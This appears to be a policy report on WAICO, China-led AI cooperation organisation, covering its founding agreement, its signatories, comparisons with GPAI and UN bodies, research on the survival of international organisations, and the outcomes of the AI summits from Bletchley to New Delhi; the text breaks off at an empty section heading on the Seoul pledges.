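Article 10 opens membership to every state and sets no criteria. Guey and colleagues noticed that the proposal had no test of values or type of government, and the signed text has none either. The Council still has to approve each application, so members could keep out a state that enough of them disliked.

According to SESEC, the Council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. This could suit a government that wants to follow the work before committing itself. Companies may give money under Article 9, but the observer status SESEC describes does not cover them.

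Article 17 makes leaving legally simple, requiring a year's notice. Magliveras thinks some members might seriously consider leaving if few other states ratify. The state in the top class would have a clear financial reason to leave, because each missing member raises the price of a unit.

### What the agreement leaves out

Article 3 does not give WAICO the power to make rules that bind its members' AI policies. Its verbs are "align", "coordinate", "promote" and "encourage". Council decisions can create duties within the organisation, above all the duty to pay dues, but these are very different from rules on how members regulate AI.

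Magliveras suggests that WAICO could produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. The UN's Global Dialogue cannot make binding rules, so UN negotiators who later wanted a text on AI regulation might have to start from WAICO's. But for WAICO to make such rules, its members would have to accept that a mandate to align governance rules includes a power to impose them, which would be hard to reconcile with the promise of no unnecessary limits. WAICO seems more likely to influence the UN through a voluntary text that many states copy into their own laws.

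WAICO would have difficulty enforcing even its own civilian limit because its functions don't include inspection. The Council could ask members to report on their activities, but Magliveras describes no duty to admit inspectors or give them access to data centres.

Certification is also absent from the list, but the Council might be able to offer it by setting up a subsidiary body to test products against standards that members had aligned. The fees might count as revenue from a cooperative project. No state would have to recognise the certificates, but a member could require them in its own public tenders, as Merova's finance ministry did in the example of the sphere.

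WAICO is not structured as a bank. Article 9 deals with income, and Magliveras mentions neither capital subscribed by members nor a power to lend. A member that wants to borrow for a data centre will still have to go to a development bank, a commercial lender or another government. The borrower could find a supplier through the supply-and-demand platform, but the Council would not control the terms of the loan.

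The agreement creates no court, and Magliveras describes no procedure for settling disputes between members. This matters little while WAICO holds meetings and runs courses, but it would matter much more if one member accused another of cutting off a service that its hospitals relied on.

### The threshold and the present position

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, completed an AI treaty in 2024. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and several other countries signed this Framework Convention in Vilnius that September. The World Economic Forum (2024) called it the first legally binding international agreement meant to align AI systems with democratic values. In the preamble to the convention's Greek version, *Σύμβαση-πλαίσιο του Συμβουλίου της Ευρώπης σχετικά με την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, the parties recognise the value of extending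 their cooperation to other states that share the same values, whereas WAICO does not require shared values.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By August 2026, almost two years after the signing, it had none, according to Magliveras, and fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it. WAICO needs three ratifications and obtained its first in less than four months.

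The difference in speed is weaker evidence of support for WAICO than it looks. States that ratify the European convention accept duties about how they govern AI and may have to change their laws first, while WAICO's members mainly agree to pay dues and take part. The only state that has ratified WAICO's agreement also proposed the organisation and will host it. Further ratifications, from governments with less invested in the project, would be stronger evidence of demand for it.

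WAICO does not yet legally exist, because its founding treaty has not entered into force, which is normally when an organisation founded by treaty acquires its legal existence. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) nevertheless described it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, and President Xi announced in July that it had come into being. Until the treaty enters into force, WAICO has no Council able to vote and no dues to collect, although China can spend its own money on preparations.

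On 9 November, three days after the vote in China's legislature, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would work to bring the organisation into operation. He described the founding process as still under way, according to 曹 and 孙's Xinhua report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). He did not name a second state that had ratified, a date for a Council session, a head of the Secretariat or a budget.

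*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a 15 November commentary in China's *Economic Daily* (经济日报), also placed WAICO in its preparatory stage and argued that cooperation on governing AI cannot wait. Two more ratifications would be enough to open the organisation, but Magliveras presumes that its sponsors would prefer all the signatories to ratify at nearly the same time. If China waits for a broad membership, the courses and services will start later, but opening with three members would allow two of them to adopt the first budget.

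## Who has joined, and how the organisation compares with other AI bodies

By early August 2026, 37 states had signed WAICO's founding agreement. Twenty-nine signed on 16 July, Dominica on 30 July and seven more on 31 July. Five of those seven signed at a group meeting described in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). 曹 and 孙 report that a 38th state had joined by November but do not name it. SESEC lists the first 37 by region and counts Russia in Asia.

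| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
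| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A Chinese estimate cited by SESEC says the 37 signatories account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. But their share of the population is lower, at roughly 40 percent, or about 3.3 billion people, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of those. The signatories are 37 of 197 states, or 19 percent. Support is strongest near China. Four of the five Central Asian states and seven of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed, compared with fewer than a quarter of African states.

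### Who stayed out, and what the signatories hoped for

None of the 37 is a member of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies that hosts GPAI. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not among them either. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened in Shanghai the day after the signing, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). That total combines countries and organisations, so we can't tell from it how many governments attended without signing.

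The official accounts of the signing give no reasons for the absences, and absence is only weak evidence that a state has refused to join. Eight states that were missing on 16 July signed two weeks later. Others may be waiting to see the Council's rules, or who ratifies. India was a founding member of GPAI and hosted both GPAI's 2024 summit and a global AI summit in February 2026. It already has other platforms, so it may have less need to join this one, though its government has not given that as a reason.

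Signatories gave general reasons for joining. Ethiopia's Ministry of Innovation and Technology said that joining reflected its commitment to AI, "digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). As Xinhua reported it, the statement mentioned no project or sum of money. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was more ambitious and told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of AI, Xinhua reported.

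### A comparison of fifteen bodies and agreements

For their June comparison, Guey and colleagues chose prominent examples from four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies of the Global South, and China-led initiatives. They coded each example from a public document.

The first variable was the condition for entry, such as shared values, technical capability or location in a region. A related score for breadth ran from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. For priorities, the team rated how strongly each text emphasised seven families of principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Five of the seven went into a single index:

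orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means rights and safety dominate. The team also scored emphasis on closing the global AI divide from 0 to 2. Formalisation is the five-point measure of completeness on which WAICO scored 1. The table shows nine of the fifteen cases.

| Case | Entry | Breadth | Orientation | Development | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
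| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | 1.00 | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Open to all | 1.00 | +1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional | 0.33 | +1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all | 1.00 | +1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all | 1.00 | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| GPAI | Shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 1 | 4 |
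| Council of Europe AI convention | Shared values | 0.40 | −1.5 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | 0.33 | −2.0 | 0 | 5 |

All the bodies that select members by shared values have negative scores. None of the eight Western and like-minded cases got the top mark for development, and six of them got zero. Six of the other seven got the top mark. Guey and colleagues based two views on this pattern: that WAICO fills a gap by combining open membership with a development agenda, and that a "second pole" is forming in AI governance.

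The position Guey and colleagues found for WAICO is less distinctive than that conclusion suggests. Their index adds three items and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1 and appear to favour sovereignty and development. UNESCO's recommendation scored +1. It is also open to every state and has the top mark for development. They place it near the centre of their scale, but they group GPAI, which is equally far from zero on the other side, firmly with the rights-and-safety bodies. If UNESCO's recommendation had scored half a mark lower for rights, it would have been level with China's 2023 initiative, which they count as WAICO's only neighbour.

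Two careful readers could easily differ by half a mark. The five authors, four of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, did not test whether independent coders would reach the same scores. They acknowledge this and have released their data so that others can contest the coding.

The comparison also set WAICO, then only a proposal, beside working institutions and negotiated law. The authors note that founding declarations tend to be broad because nobody has had to negotiate the details yet. Safety is more prominent in the signed agreement, which includes addressing the risks of AI as one of its four purposes. If the authors had given the proposal no credit for safety, giving full credit now would lower WAICO's orientation score from +2 to +1, the same as UNESCO's. The actual change would probably be smaller, because China's 2025 action plan already listed safety among its principles.

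Fifteen cases are a small part of the field. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg (2025), in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence*, coded more than a hundred institutions. According to Guey and colleagues' summary of the study, these institutions have no hierarchy among them and are concentrated in Europe, and many do similar work, with little division of labour. The mapping ended before the newest bodies appeared, and it covered how institutions relate to one another, not the values they promote.

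A headquarters in Shanghai and thirteen African signatories would make the field less European. Whether WAICO would reduce the duplication depends on its form. As a forum, it would join the many bodies that already issue principles. Natorski cites a UN advisory body that counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles in 2024 but found no representative global framework for coordinating them. As an agency that paid for computing time, WAICO would do something fewer AI bodies do.

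### Rescoring the signed agreement

In June, WAICO's formalisation score was 1, the joint lowest of the fifteen bodies. The signed agreement changes that score, but the new score depends on whether a written provision is enough to earn a point.

| Component | What the agreement provides | What is still missing | Point for a written provision | Point only if no further decision is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
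| Charter | The agreement itself | Two ratifications | 1 | 1 |
| Voting rules | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Two ratifications | 1 | 1 |
| Membership | Open to all states, with Council approval | Two ratifications | 1 | 1 |
| Secretariat | An organ to carry out Council decisions | A head and staff | 1 | 0 |
| Budget | Sources of income | A scale of dues and a budget | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5 | 3 |

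A score of 5 would put WAICO level with the EU AI Act and above GPAI, while a score of 3 would put it level with the UN's Global Dialogue. The lower score is more informative because it leaves out the two points for staff and money, and WAICO could not work as a development agency without them.

Guey and colleagues gave the Council of Europe's AI convention a 4 although it was not in force, so WAICO need not still score 1 just because its treaty is not in force either. The Council of Europe convention has made more progress than Magliveras's count of no ratifications by August suggested. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

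In June the authors wrote that WAICO had an unusually distinctive position but few structures for making use of it. It now scores either 3 or 5, so it is no longer at the bottom of the group.

### Three predictions against the list of members

Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's members would be mainly developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, that the founding agreement would set no test of values or politics, and that there would be little overlap with GPAI. Others could check these predictions once states had signed.

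The prediction about developing countries holds. Of the 37 signatories, 34 are outside GPAI, and SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. But most developing countries have not signed. GPAI has 46 member countries, three of which are also signatories, so the two organisations cover 80 of the world's 197 states. The other 117 belong to neither, so the idea of two poles poorly describes where most governments stand.

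The agreement sets no membership criteria, so the second prediction was also correct. It was the most likely of the three, because China had already presented the organisation as open to all.

Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are the only states on both SESEC's list and the current list of GPAI members in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. If the 37 signatories had been drawn at random from the world's 197 states, about nine would also have been GPAI members (37 × 46 ÷ 197 = 8.6). The actual overlap is about a third of that, so the third prediction also holds.

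The reason for the low overlap is less clear. Guey and colleagues said in advance that it would reflect states choosing opposite sides, because WAICO formally excludes nobody. However, the divide is between OECD members and all other states. All 38 OECD members belong to GPAI, and none of them has signed the WAICO agreement. Of GPAI's other eight members (Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore), three signed, or 38 percent, compared with 34 of the 151 states outside GPAI, or 23 percent. A single signature changes the percentage a great deal in a group of eight, but there is no sign that belonging to GPAI in itself keeps a state out of WAICO.

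GPAI's entry rules also keep the overlap low. An applicant must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. It pays €20,000 a year, and a single existing member can block its admission. Merova's digital ministry could probably afford the fee, but with forty staff it might struggle to supply the experts. If Merova then joined only WAICO, it would appear to have chosen a side, even though it had been eligible for only one of the two bodies.

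GPAI applies its test of "shared values" more loosely than the term implies. When GPAI began in 2020, its founders referred to its members' democratic values. In February 2026 it admitted Malta and Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. When welcoming them, GPAI (2026) still described expansion "on the basis of shared values" as an important objective.

Overlaps exist beyond GPAI. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and signed the WAICO agreement less than two years later. Kazakhstan also belongs to the American-led Pax Silica. Both countries evidently saw no need to choose between WAICO and these other arrangements.

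### Competitor, complement or coordinator

Guey and colleagues suggested that WAICO might become a competitor to the Western-led bodies, a complement to the United Nations, or a coordinator for the Global South.

The membership only partly supports the view that WAICO is a competitor. WAICO has attracted states that GPAI did not have, and the three states that joined both are still on GPAI's list, so it has not taken members from any other body so far. It could still compete for influence over the majority of states, which belong to neither body.

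WAICO's declared purpose is consistent with complementing the UN. SESEC lists support for the UN among WAICO's three work priorities, including help with the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Every signatory is also a UN member, and none had to leave the UN process to join. Shared membership does not rule out rivalry, however, and Guey and colleagues warn that WAICO and the UN could end up competing for the loyalty of developing countries.

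The authors think WAICO is best understood as a coordinator, a caucus with a headquarters where developing countries would work out a common position to take to larger meetings. The absence of OECD members should make such positions easier to agree. But WAICO could not claim to speak for the Global South as a whole without India, Egypt or Saudi Arabia, and its members include Russia and Belarus. Members' interests also differ, because China sells AI systems and most of the others would be buying them. They might readily agree to oppose export controls but find it much harder to agree on prices or on where a supplier may store buyers' data.

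A caucus is a kind of diplomatic forum, but Ethiopia's stated reasons for joining have more to do with technology than with common positions. Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry also spoke in November of practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to 曹 and 孙. If members joined mainly for services, they may put little effort into drafting joint texts. They will have an early opportunity to present a joint text at the second session of the UN's Global Dialogue.

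## How often international organisations survive or change form

A caucus and a service provider need different staff and budgets, and the members of a new organisation may take years to settle on one form. Some organisations close before their members decide, and others meet for decades but achieve little. Political scientists have counted both outcomes, and their figures are a starting point for judging a young AI body.

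### How many die, and when

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traces 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. It includes only those with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) had ceased to exist.

Successors took over the work of 61 of the organisations that died, and another 40 merged with an existing body or became part of one. Member states dissolved 58, and 48 lapsed through inactivity. Only about a fifth of the 561 ended without handing their work to another organisation.

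A typical organisation lasts much longer than the average age at death of 23 years, which leaves out the 343 organisations that were still running. In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) included survivors by estimating the chance that an organisation gets through each year of age. If 100 organisations reach the age of five and two end that year, the chance of getting through the year is 98 percent. Multiplying these yearly chances together gives the share that reaches any given age. From a sample of 150 organisations, they estimated that half last about 65 years or more before they die, merge or give way to a successor.

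International organisations are most likely to die in their first three decades. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni tracked every organisation in her data for at least ten years after its founding, and 47 of them, or 8 percent, died within that time. About 20 percent died within twenty years, though the true figure must be higher because the youngest organisations had not yet reached that age. These rates exclude projects that collapsed between the signing of their treaty and their first meeting, and WAICO is still at that stage.

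International organisations end more often around periods of political upheaval. A quarter of existing organisations ended in the 1930s and 29 percent in the 1940s, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s. The rate rose to 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

Survival also varies with the type of work an organisation does. Of the 47 organisations running in 1914, 16 did not survive the First World War and the decade after it. Those 16 included six of the ten economic bodies and both security bodies, but only two of the nineteen technical ones. The International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union were among the survivors. Over the full two centuries, technical and scientific organisations were about 40 percent less likely to die in any given year than economic ones.

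An AI body that worked on test methods might share this advantage, but technical work can become political. A European conference on common railway standards existed in name only after the First World War. Armies moved troops by rail, so France and Germany competed for control of the conference, and it dissolved in 1938.

Organisations with more members also survived more often. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni estimates that each additional member is associated with about a 3 percent lower risk of ending. On that estimate, a body with 38 members would face about a third of the risk of a body with three. But she counted members when each organisation ended, or in 2015 if it was still running, and she warns that successful organisations may simply attract more members.

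The evidence on open membership is less clear. During the First World War, 17 percent of the organisations open to all states ceased to exist, compared with 52 percent of the restricted ones. But in the regression for the whole period, which also controls for region, restricted membership is associated with a lower risk of ceasing to exist. Most organisations with a global membership are also open to every state, so the data can hardly separate the effects of the two features, and WAICO's open membership is only weak evidence that it will last.

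### How many do much

An international organisation can stay active after it stops being useful. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. She classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as expected, as a zombie if it was still active but trade fell short, and as dead if it had no visible activity. Across all the years, about 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

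Expected trade came from a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common language. The model predicts average trade, so some groups of countries will fall below the prediction even if their organisations work well. Members may also trade heavily for reasons unrelated to the organisation. The zombie figure is therefore less precise than it looks. AI has no equivalent benchmark, but one possible test would be whether public researchers in member states had more computing time than those in similar non-member countries.

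Zombie organisations can revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic body, met in full in 2012 for the first time in eighteen years. They can also succeed at something other than their original purpose. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, made little progress on trade, but in 1990 it moved into security and intervened in Liberia's civil war.

Gray's explanation centres on staff. Her proxy for how easily an organisation can recruit was the extra pay the US State Department gives employees posted to the headquarters city. Organisations in less attractive cities were more likely to be zombies. The allowance for Georgetown, Guyana, where the Caribbean Community has its headquarters, was 25 percent in 2007, and a report commissioned by the organisation described young professionals who stayed only long enough to improve their CVs.

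Gray doubts that governments put organisations they expect to fail in cities where few people want to work, because states would be unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for a body they thought useless. A city's appeal can also change after it is chosen. Guyana was relatively prosperous when the Caribbean Community chose Georgetown. Gray's result also held when she accounted for how similarly members voted at the UN, a measure of how well they got on.

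Her other measure was how independent the secretariat was in practice. The scale ran from no independence, through giving advice and amending proposals, to making the main decisions itself. Organisations with more independent secretariats were more likely to be living ones. By that standard, a good location would not be enough for WAICO, because its Secretariat exists to carry out the Council's decisions.

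### Whether a large secretariat keeps an organisation alive

Debre and Dijkstra tested which features of an organisation's design are linked to long life. Of the 150 organisations they studied, 89 were still running in 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had become part of another body. Staff size stood out among the features tested. In the period since 1945, the yearly risk of death for organisations with more than fifty permanent staff was about a ninth of that for smaller ones.

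Only four large organisations in the sample ceased to exist. Three ended because of major political changes: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, and the Soviet bloc's economic council. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, is the closest precedent for an AI organisation, since governments created it to cooperate on computing. Debre and Dijkstra attribute its end to rapid change in the field and competition from UNESCO, and an AI body today faces both.

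The size of a secretariat may be a sign of support rather than a cause of survival. Suppose that half of 100 organisations have strong backing from their members, that this backing cuts the chance of death from 50 to 10 percent, and that the size of the secretariat has no effect.

| Backing | Secretariat | Organisations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Large | 40 | 4 |
| Strong | Small | 10 | 1 |
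| Weak | Large | 10 | 5 |
| Weak | Small | 40 | 20 |

A researcher who did not know which organisations had backing would find that 18 percent of the large organisations died, compared with 42 percent of the small ones. Hiring more staff would appear to help organisations survive, although in this example it has no effect on survival. Debre and Dijkstra accept that organisations may be strong because major powers invest in them, and claim only that size and survival are related.

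The staff figures are also weak because exact numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for bodies that had failed. The researchers classed an organisation as small if descriptions of it gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so some failed organisations may count as small because nobody wrote much about them.

Some evidence suggests that staff can help an international organisation survive when states reduce their support. After the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for larger pledges from other states and kept working. But Dijkstra and von Allwörden (2025), in *The Survival of International Organizations*, drew on six cases and more than 100 interviews and found that some officials fought hard for their organisations while others were much more cautious.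 Officials' ability to respond depended on leadership, internal structure and outside contacts.

Debre and Dijkstra found no clear sign that flexible rules, such as withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures or loosely worded mandates, help an organisation survive. Few organisations in their data lack such rules, which limits the comparison. States facing uncertainty may well still write flexible agreements, as rational design theory predicts.

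Majority voting was a partial exception. Organisations that allowed it were at greater risk in roughly their first ten years and at lower risk afterwards. WAICO would be in this group because its fallback is a two-thirds vote.

Researchers disagree about how much outside events affect whether international organisations survive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, treats outside shocks as a leading reason organisations end. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from wars between members, falling national income or shifts in power. These results may both hold, because a world war or the collapse of a bloc can endanger many organisations at once, and those with more staff or stronger backing may be the ones that survive.

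### What happens when members leave

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, examined 532 organisations, of which 136 had died without a successor. Withdrawals in general did not raise the risk of death, even when several states left. In 40 percent of cases the state that left later returned.

The departure of a founding member, by contrast, was associated with about five times the usual risk that the organisation would die in the following year. The proposed explanation is that founders lend an organisation legitimacy and remember what it was for. But about 0.7 percent of organisations die each year, so this estimate must rest on only a handful of deaths following the 74 withdrawals by founders.

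Organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful state left, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that such exits may prompt reform or leave a more united group behind. But the estimated risk of death was practically zero, which indicates that no organisation in the analysis died in the year after a powerful member left. There were about 100 such withdrawals, and at the ordinary death rate fewer than one death would be expected, so finding none is not very surprising. The researchers report mostly similar results over longer periods.

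China is both a founder of WAICO and its largest economy, so the two findings imply opposite outcomes if China left. Common sense is a better guide here, since China also hosts WAICO and may be its main funder.

### Three organisations that changed form

#### From Marshall Plan aid to the OECD

The United States created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe. It allocated aid, monitored each country's recovery and coordinated economic policies. In this report's terms, the OEEC was largely a development agency that also served as a forum.

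Its main task then ended. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, describes how the money ran out in the 1950s and the organisation produced less and less. Negotiations on a European free trade area could have given it a new purpose, but they failed. Members still kept meeting, which gave them a place to discuss what the organisation should become.

The OEEC's members signed a new convention with the United States and Canada in 1960, and the OECD replaced the OEEC the following year, with the two countries as full members. The new organisation collected data, reviewed countries' policies and coordinated development aid. The change turned an agency into mainly a forum, which now hosts GPAI. Debre and Dijkstra classify this as a replacement, which they count as a type of failure, although the headquarters stayed in Paris and most of the members were the same. A high "failure"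 rate can therefore include some of the most successful changes of form.

#### From the Shanghai Five to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan signed an agreement in Shanghai in 1996 on military confidence-building along their borders. A second agreement in 1997 limited the forces stationed there. The group, known as the Shanghai Five, had no permanent staff and consisted mainly of a yearly summit.

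With the border agreements in place, the leaders began to address armed groups and separatism. The threat became more urgent in 1999, when bombs exploded in Uzbekistan's capital, Tashkent, and militants crossed into Kyrgyzstan. Uzbekistan joined the five in June 2001 to found the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), and the members signed a convention against terrorism, separatism and extremism on the same day. They adopted a charter in 2002. By 2004 the SCO had a secretariat in Beijing and an anti-terrorism centre in Tashkent.

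The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) gained a legal basis and staff, but remained mostly a forum. In 2010 China proposed an SCO development bank, which would have made the organisation more like an agency. China could have paid for much of the bank, but Russia was reluctant, and members did not take the political decision to create it until 2025.

#### How the nuclear agency came to inspect

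The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Its statute provided for both promoting peaceful nuclear technology and applying safeguards, which are checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In its first years, the agency did far more promotion. Supplier countries such as the United States usually checked their own exports under bilateral agreements, and the Soviet Union and India opposed a strong inspection role for the agency.

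The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1961 safeguards document covered only smaller reactors. The Soviet Union became more supportive of safeguards in 1963, and the agency extended the rules to large reactors the next year. The United States also began to hand over the checking of its nuclear exports to the agency, which gave the inspectors more work.

The largest change came from outside the agency, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Even then, inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, and the agency responded with the 1997 model agreement, which gave inspectors wider access.

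### What came before each change

| Change | Pressure | Backing | Staff already in place | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEEC to OECD | Aid ended and trade talks failed | The United States became a full member | A working headquarters in Paris | New convention in 1960 |
| Shanghai Five to SCO | Militant attacks in Central Asia | China and Russia | None | Declaration in 2001, charter in 2002 |
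| IAEA from promotion to safeguards | Fear that more states would build nuclear weapons | The United States, later joined by the Soviet Union | A small inspection staff | Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 |

In each case, members had a pressing reason to act, powerful states supported the change, and a new agreement gave it legal force. An able secretariat was less essential, since the Shanghai Five had none.

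The World Bank shows that staff and leaders can play a larger part in changing an organisation. The Marshall Plan had taken over much of the bank's original task of postwar reconstruction, and in the 1950s the bank mainly financed power and infrastructure projects. George Woods, the bank's president from 1963 to 1968, made economic research central to lending and turned the bank's attention to newly independent countries. According to Gray's 2026 brief, the bank's range of work expanded greatly. It did not need a new founding treaty for this, though it already had money to lend.

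These organisations are famous because they changed successfully, so they cannot show how often the same conditions lead to failure. The Warsaw Pact also lost its purpose, and its members dissolved it in 1991. A crisis gives governments a reason to reconsider an organisation, and they may decide to close it.

### If a young AI body met the same conditions

If WAICO held its yearly plenary but its training courses came to nothing, Gray's brief would class it as stagnating. She distinguishes stagnation from decline because regular meetings can preserve a body that members later put to another use, as they did with the OEEC. She recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and output with its own past. A new body has no past to compare, so one quiet year would reveal little.

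If a sponsor offered to pay for computing centres, other large members might delay the plan because they feared the sponsor's influence, as happened with the SCO's bank. If members accepted the offer and the sponsor later lost interest, they would need other donors or staff who could find some. A government such as Merova's would be wise to keep copies of its data and models outside those centres.

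A serious AI accident might persuade members that they need inspections. Unlike the IAEA, WAICO has no inspection function to expand, so members would have to amend its agreement or negotiate a separate treaty. The states with the most powerful AI systems would also have to agree to admit inspectors.

If members came to want very different things, they might replace the organisation with another. Debre and Dijkstra found that replacement was more likely where members' votes at the UN diverged, and where the organisation had few powers to mediate disputes or put pressure on its members. WAICO's agreement gives it few powers to do either.

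If WAICO opened with only three members and one withdrew, it would fall below the three-state minimum that researchers use to define an intergovernmental organisation. They would then record it as dead, even if the two remaining governments kept the Shanghai office open.

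## The record of AI bodies that work as diplomatic forums

An organisation with little money and few staff can still hold meetings. GPAI, the AI summits and the UN's Global Dialogue all relied mainly on meetings from the start, and together provide six years of evidence about AI forums. Governments can set up a forum quickly and cheaply, but its effects are much harder to identify because some of those who made promises were already doing what they promised.

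### How a forum produces a text

Usually, a forum's host or chair sets the agenda, someone drafts a text, governments negotiate it, states or companies make pledges, and someone later checks whether they kept them. Natorski found that governments keep control from agenda-setting to implementation, even when companies, academics and campaigners take part. These groups contribute mostly during consultations.

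Much of the bargaining takes place before the delegates arrive. More than 2,000 people took part in the first summit on military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint text beforehand. A chair can also shape a text to suit one important state. An official told Natorski that the South Korean chair of the OECD's talks on AI principles had aimed for a text the United States could accept.

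An agreed text does not by itself change how anyone builds or uses AI. Its wording may matter later, if a legislature copies it into law or a diplomat cites it in another negotiation. A pledge can have a quicker effect if it names an action, a deadline and the party responsible, because outsiders can then check whether it was kept and embarrass the party if it wasn't. The AI summits produced one pledge of this kind, in Seoul.

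### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who endorsed the governments' text | Who held back | What it contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 participants, including the United States, China and India | No leading AI power | A warning that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | The United Kingdom, South Korea and others | China | Compatible national rules and more AI safety institutes |
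| Paris, February 2025 | More than 60, including China and India | The United States and the United Kingdom | Principles for "inclusive and sustainable" AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No G7 member | Shared aims and voluntary initiatives |

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that China did not rule out taking part again after Seoul. China signed in Paris nine months later. The count for New Delhi comes from *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian information portal Vikaspedia. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gave an earlier count of 86 countries and two organisations, and noted that the declaration had no concrete commitments.

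The day before the United States endorsed that declaration, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). A government with that view still endorsed the text, so the text probably required very little of it.

The number of endorsements more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the warnings about danger faded. Rational design theory predicts weaker terms as a group grows, but the politics also changed over the same period. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said that Vice President J.D. Vance had used the Paris meeting to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defence institute, complained that Paris had abandoned the caution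 of the earlier meetings. The hosts also had different priorities. Belfield records that the head of the French summit wanted a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, money for computing in developing countries, and a World AI Organization to set binding standards. With only four summits, we can't separate the effect of size from those of new governments and new hosts.

Governments' own promises have had mixed results. In Seoul, they agreed to define the levels of risk at which they would act and what they would do at each level. The New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments and settled neither point. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that began at Bletchley, did better, with an interim edition ready for Seoul six months later.

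### Whether companies kept the Seoul pledges

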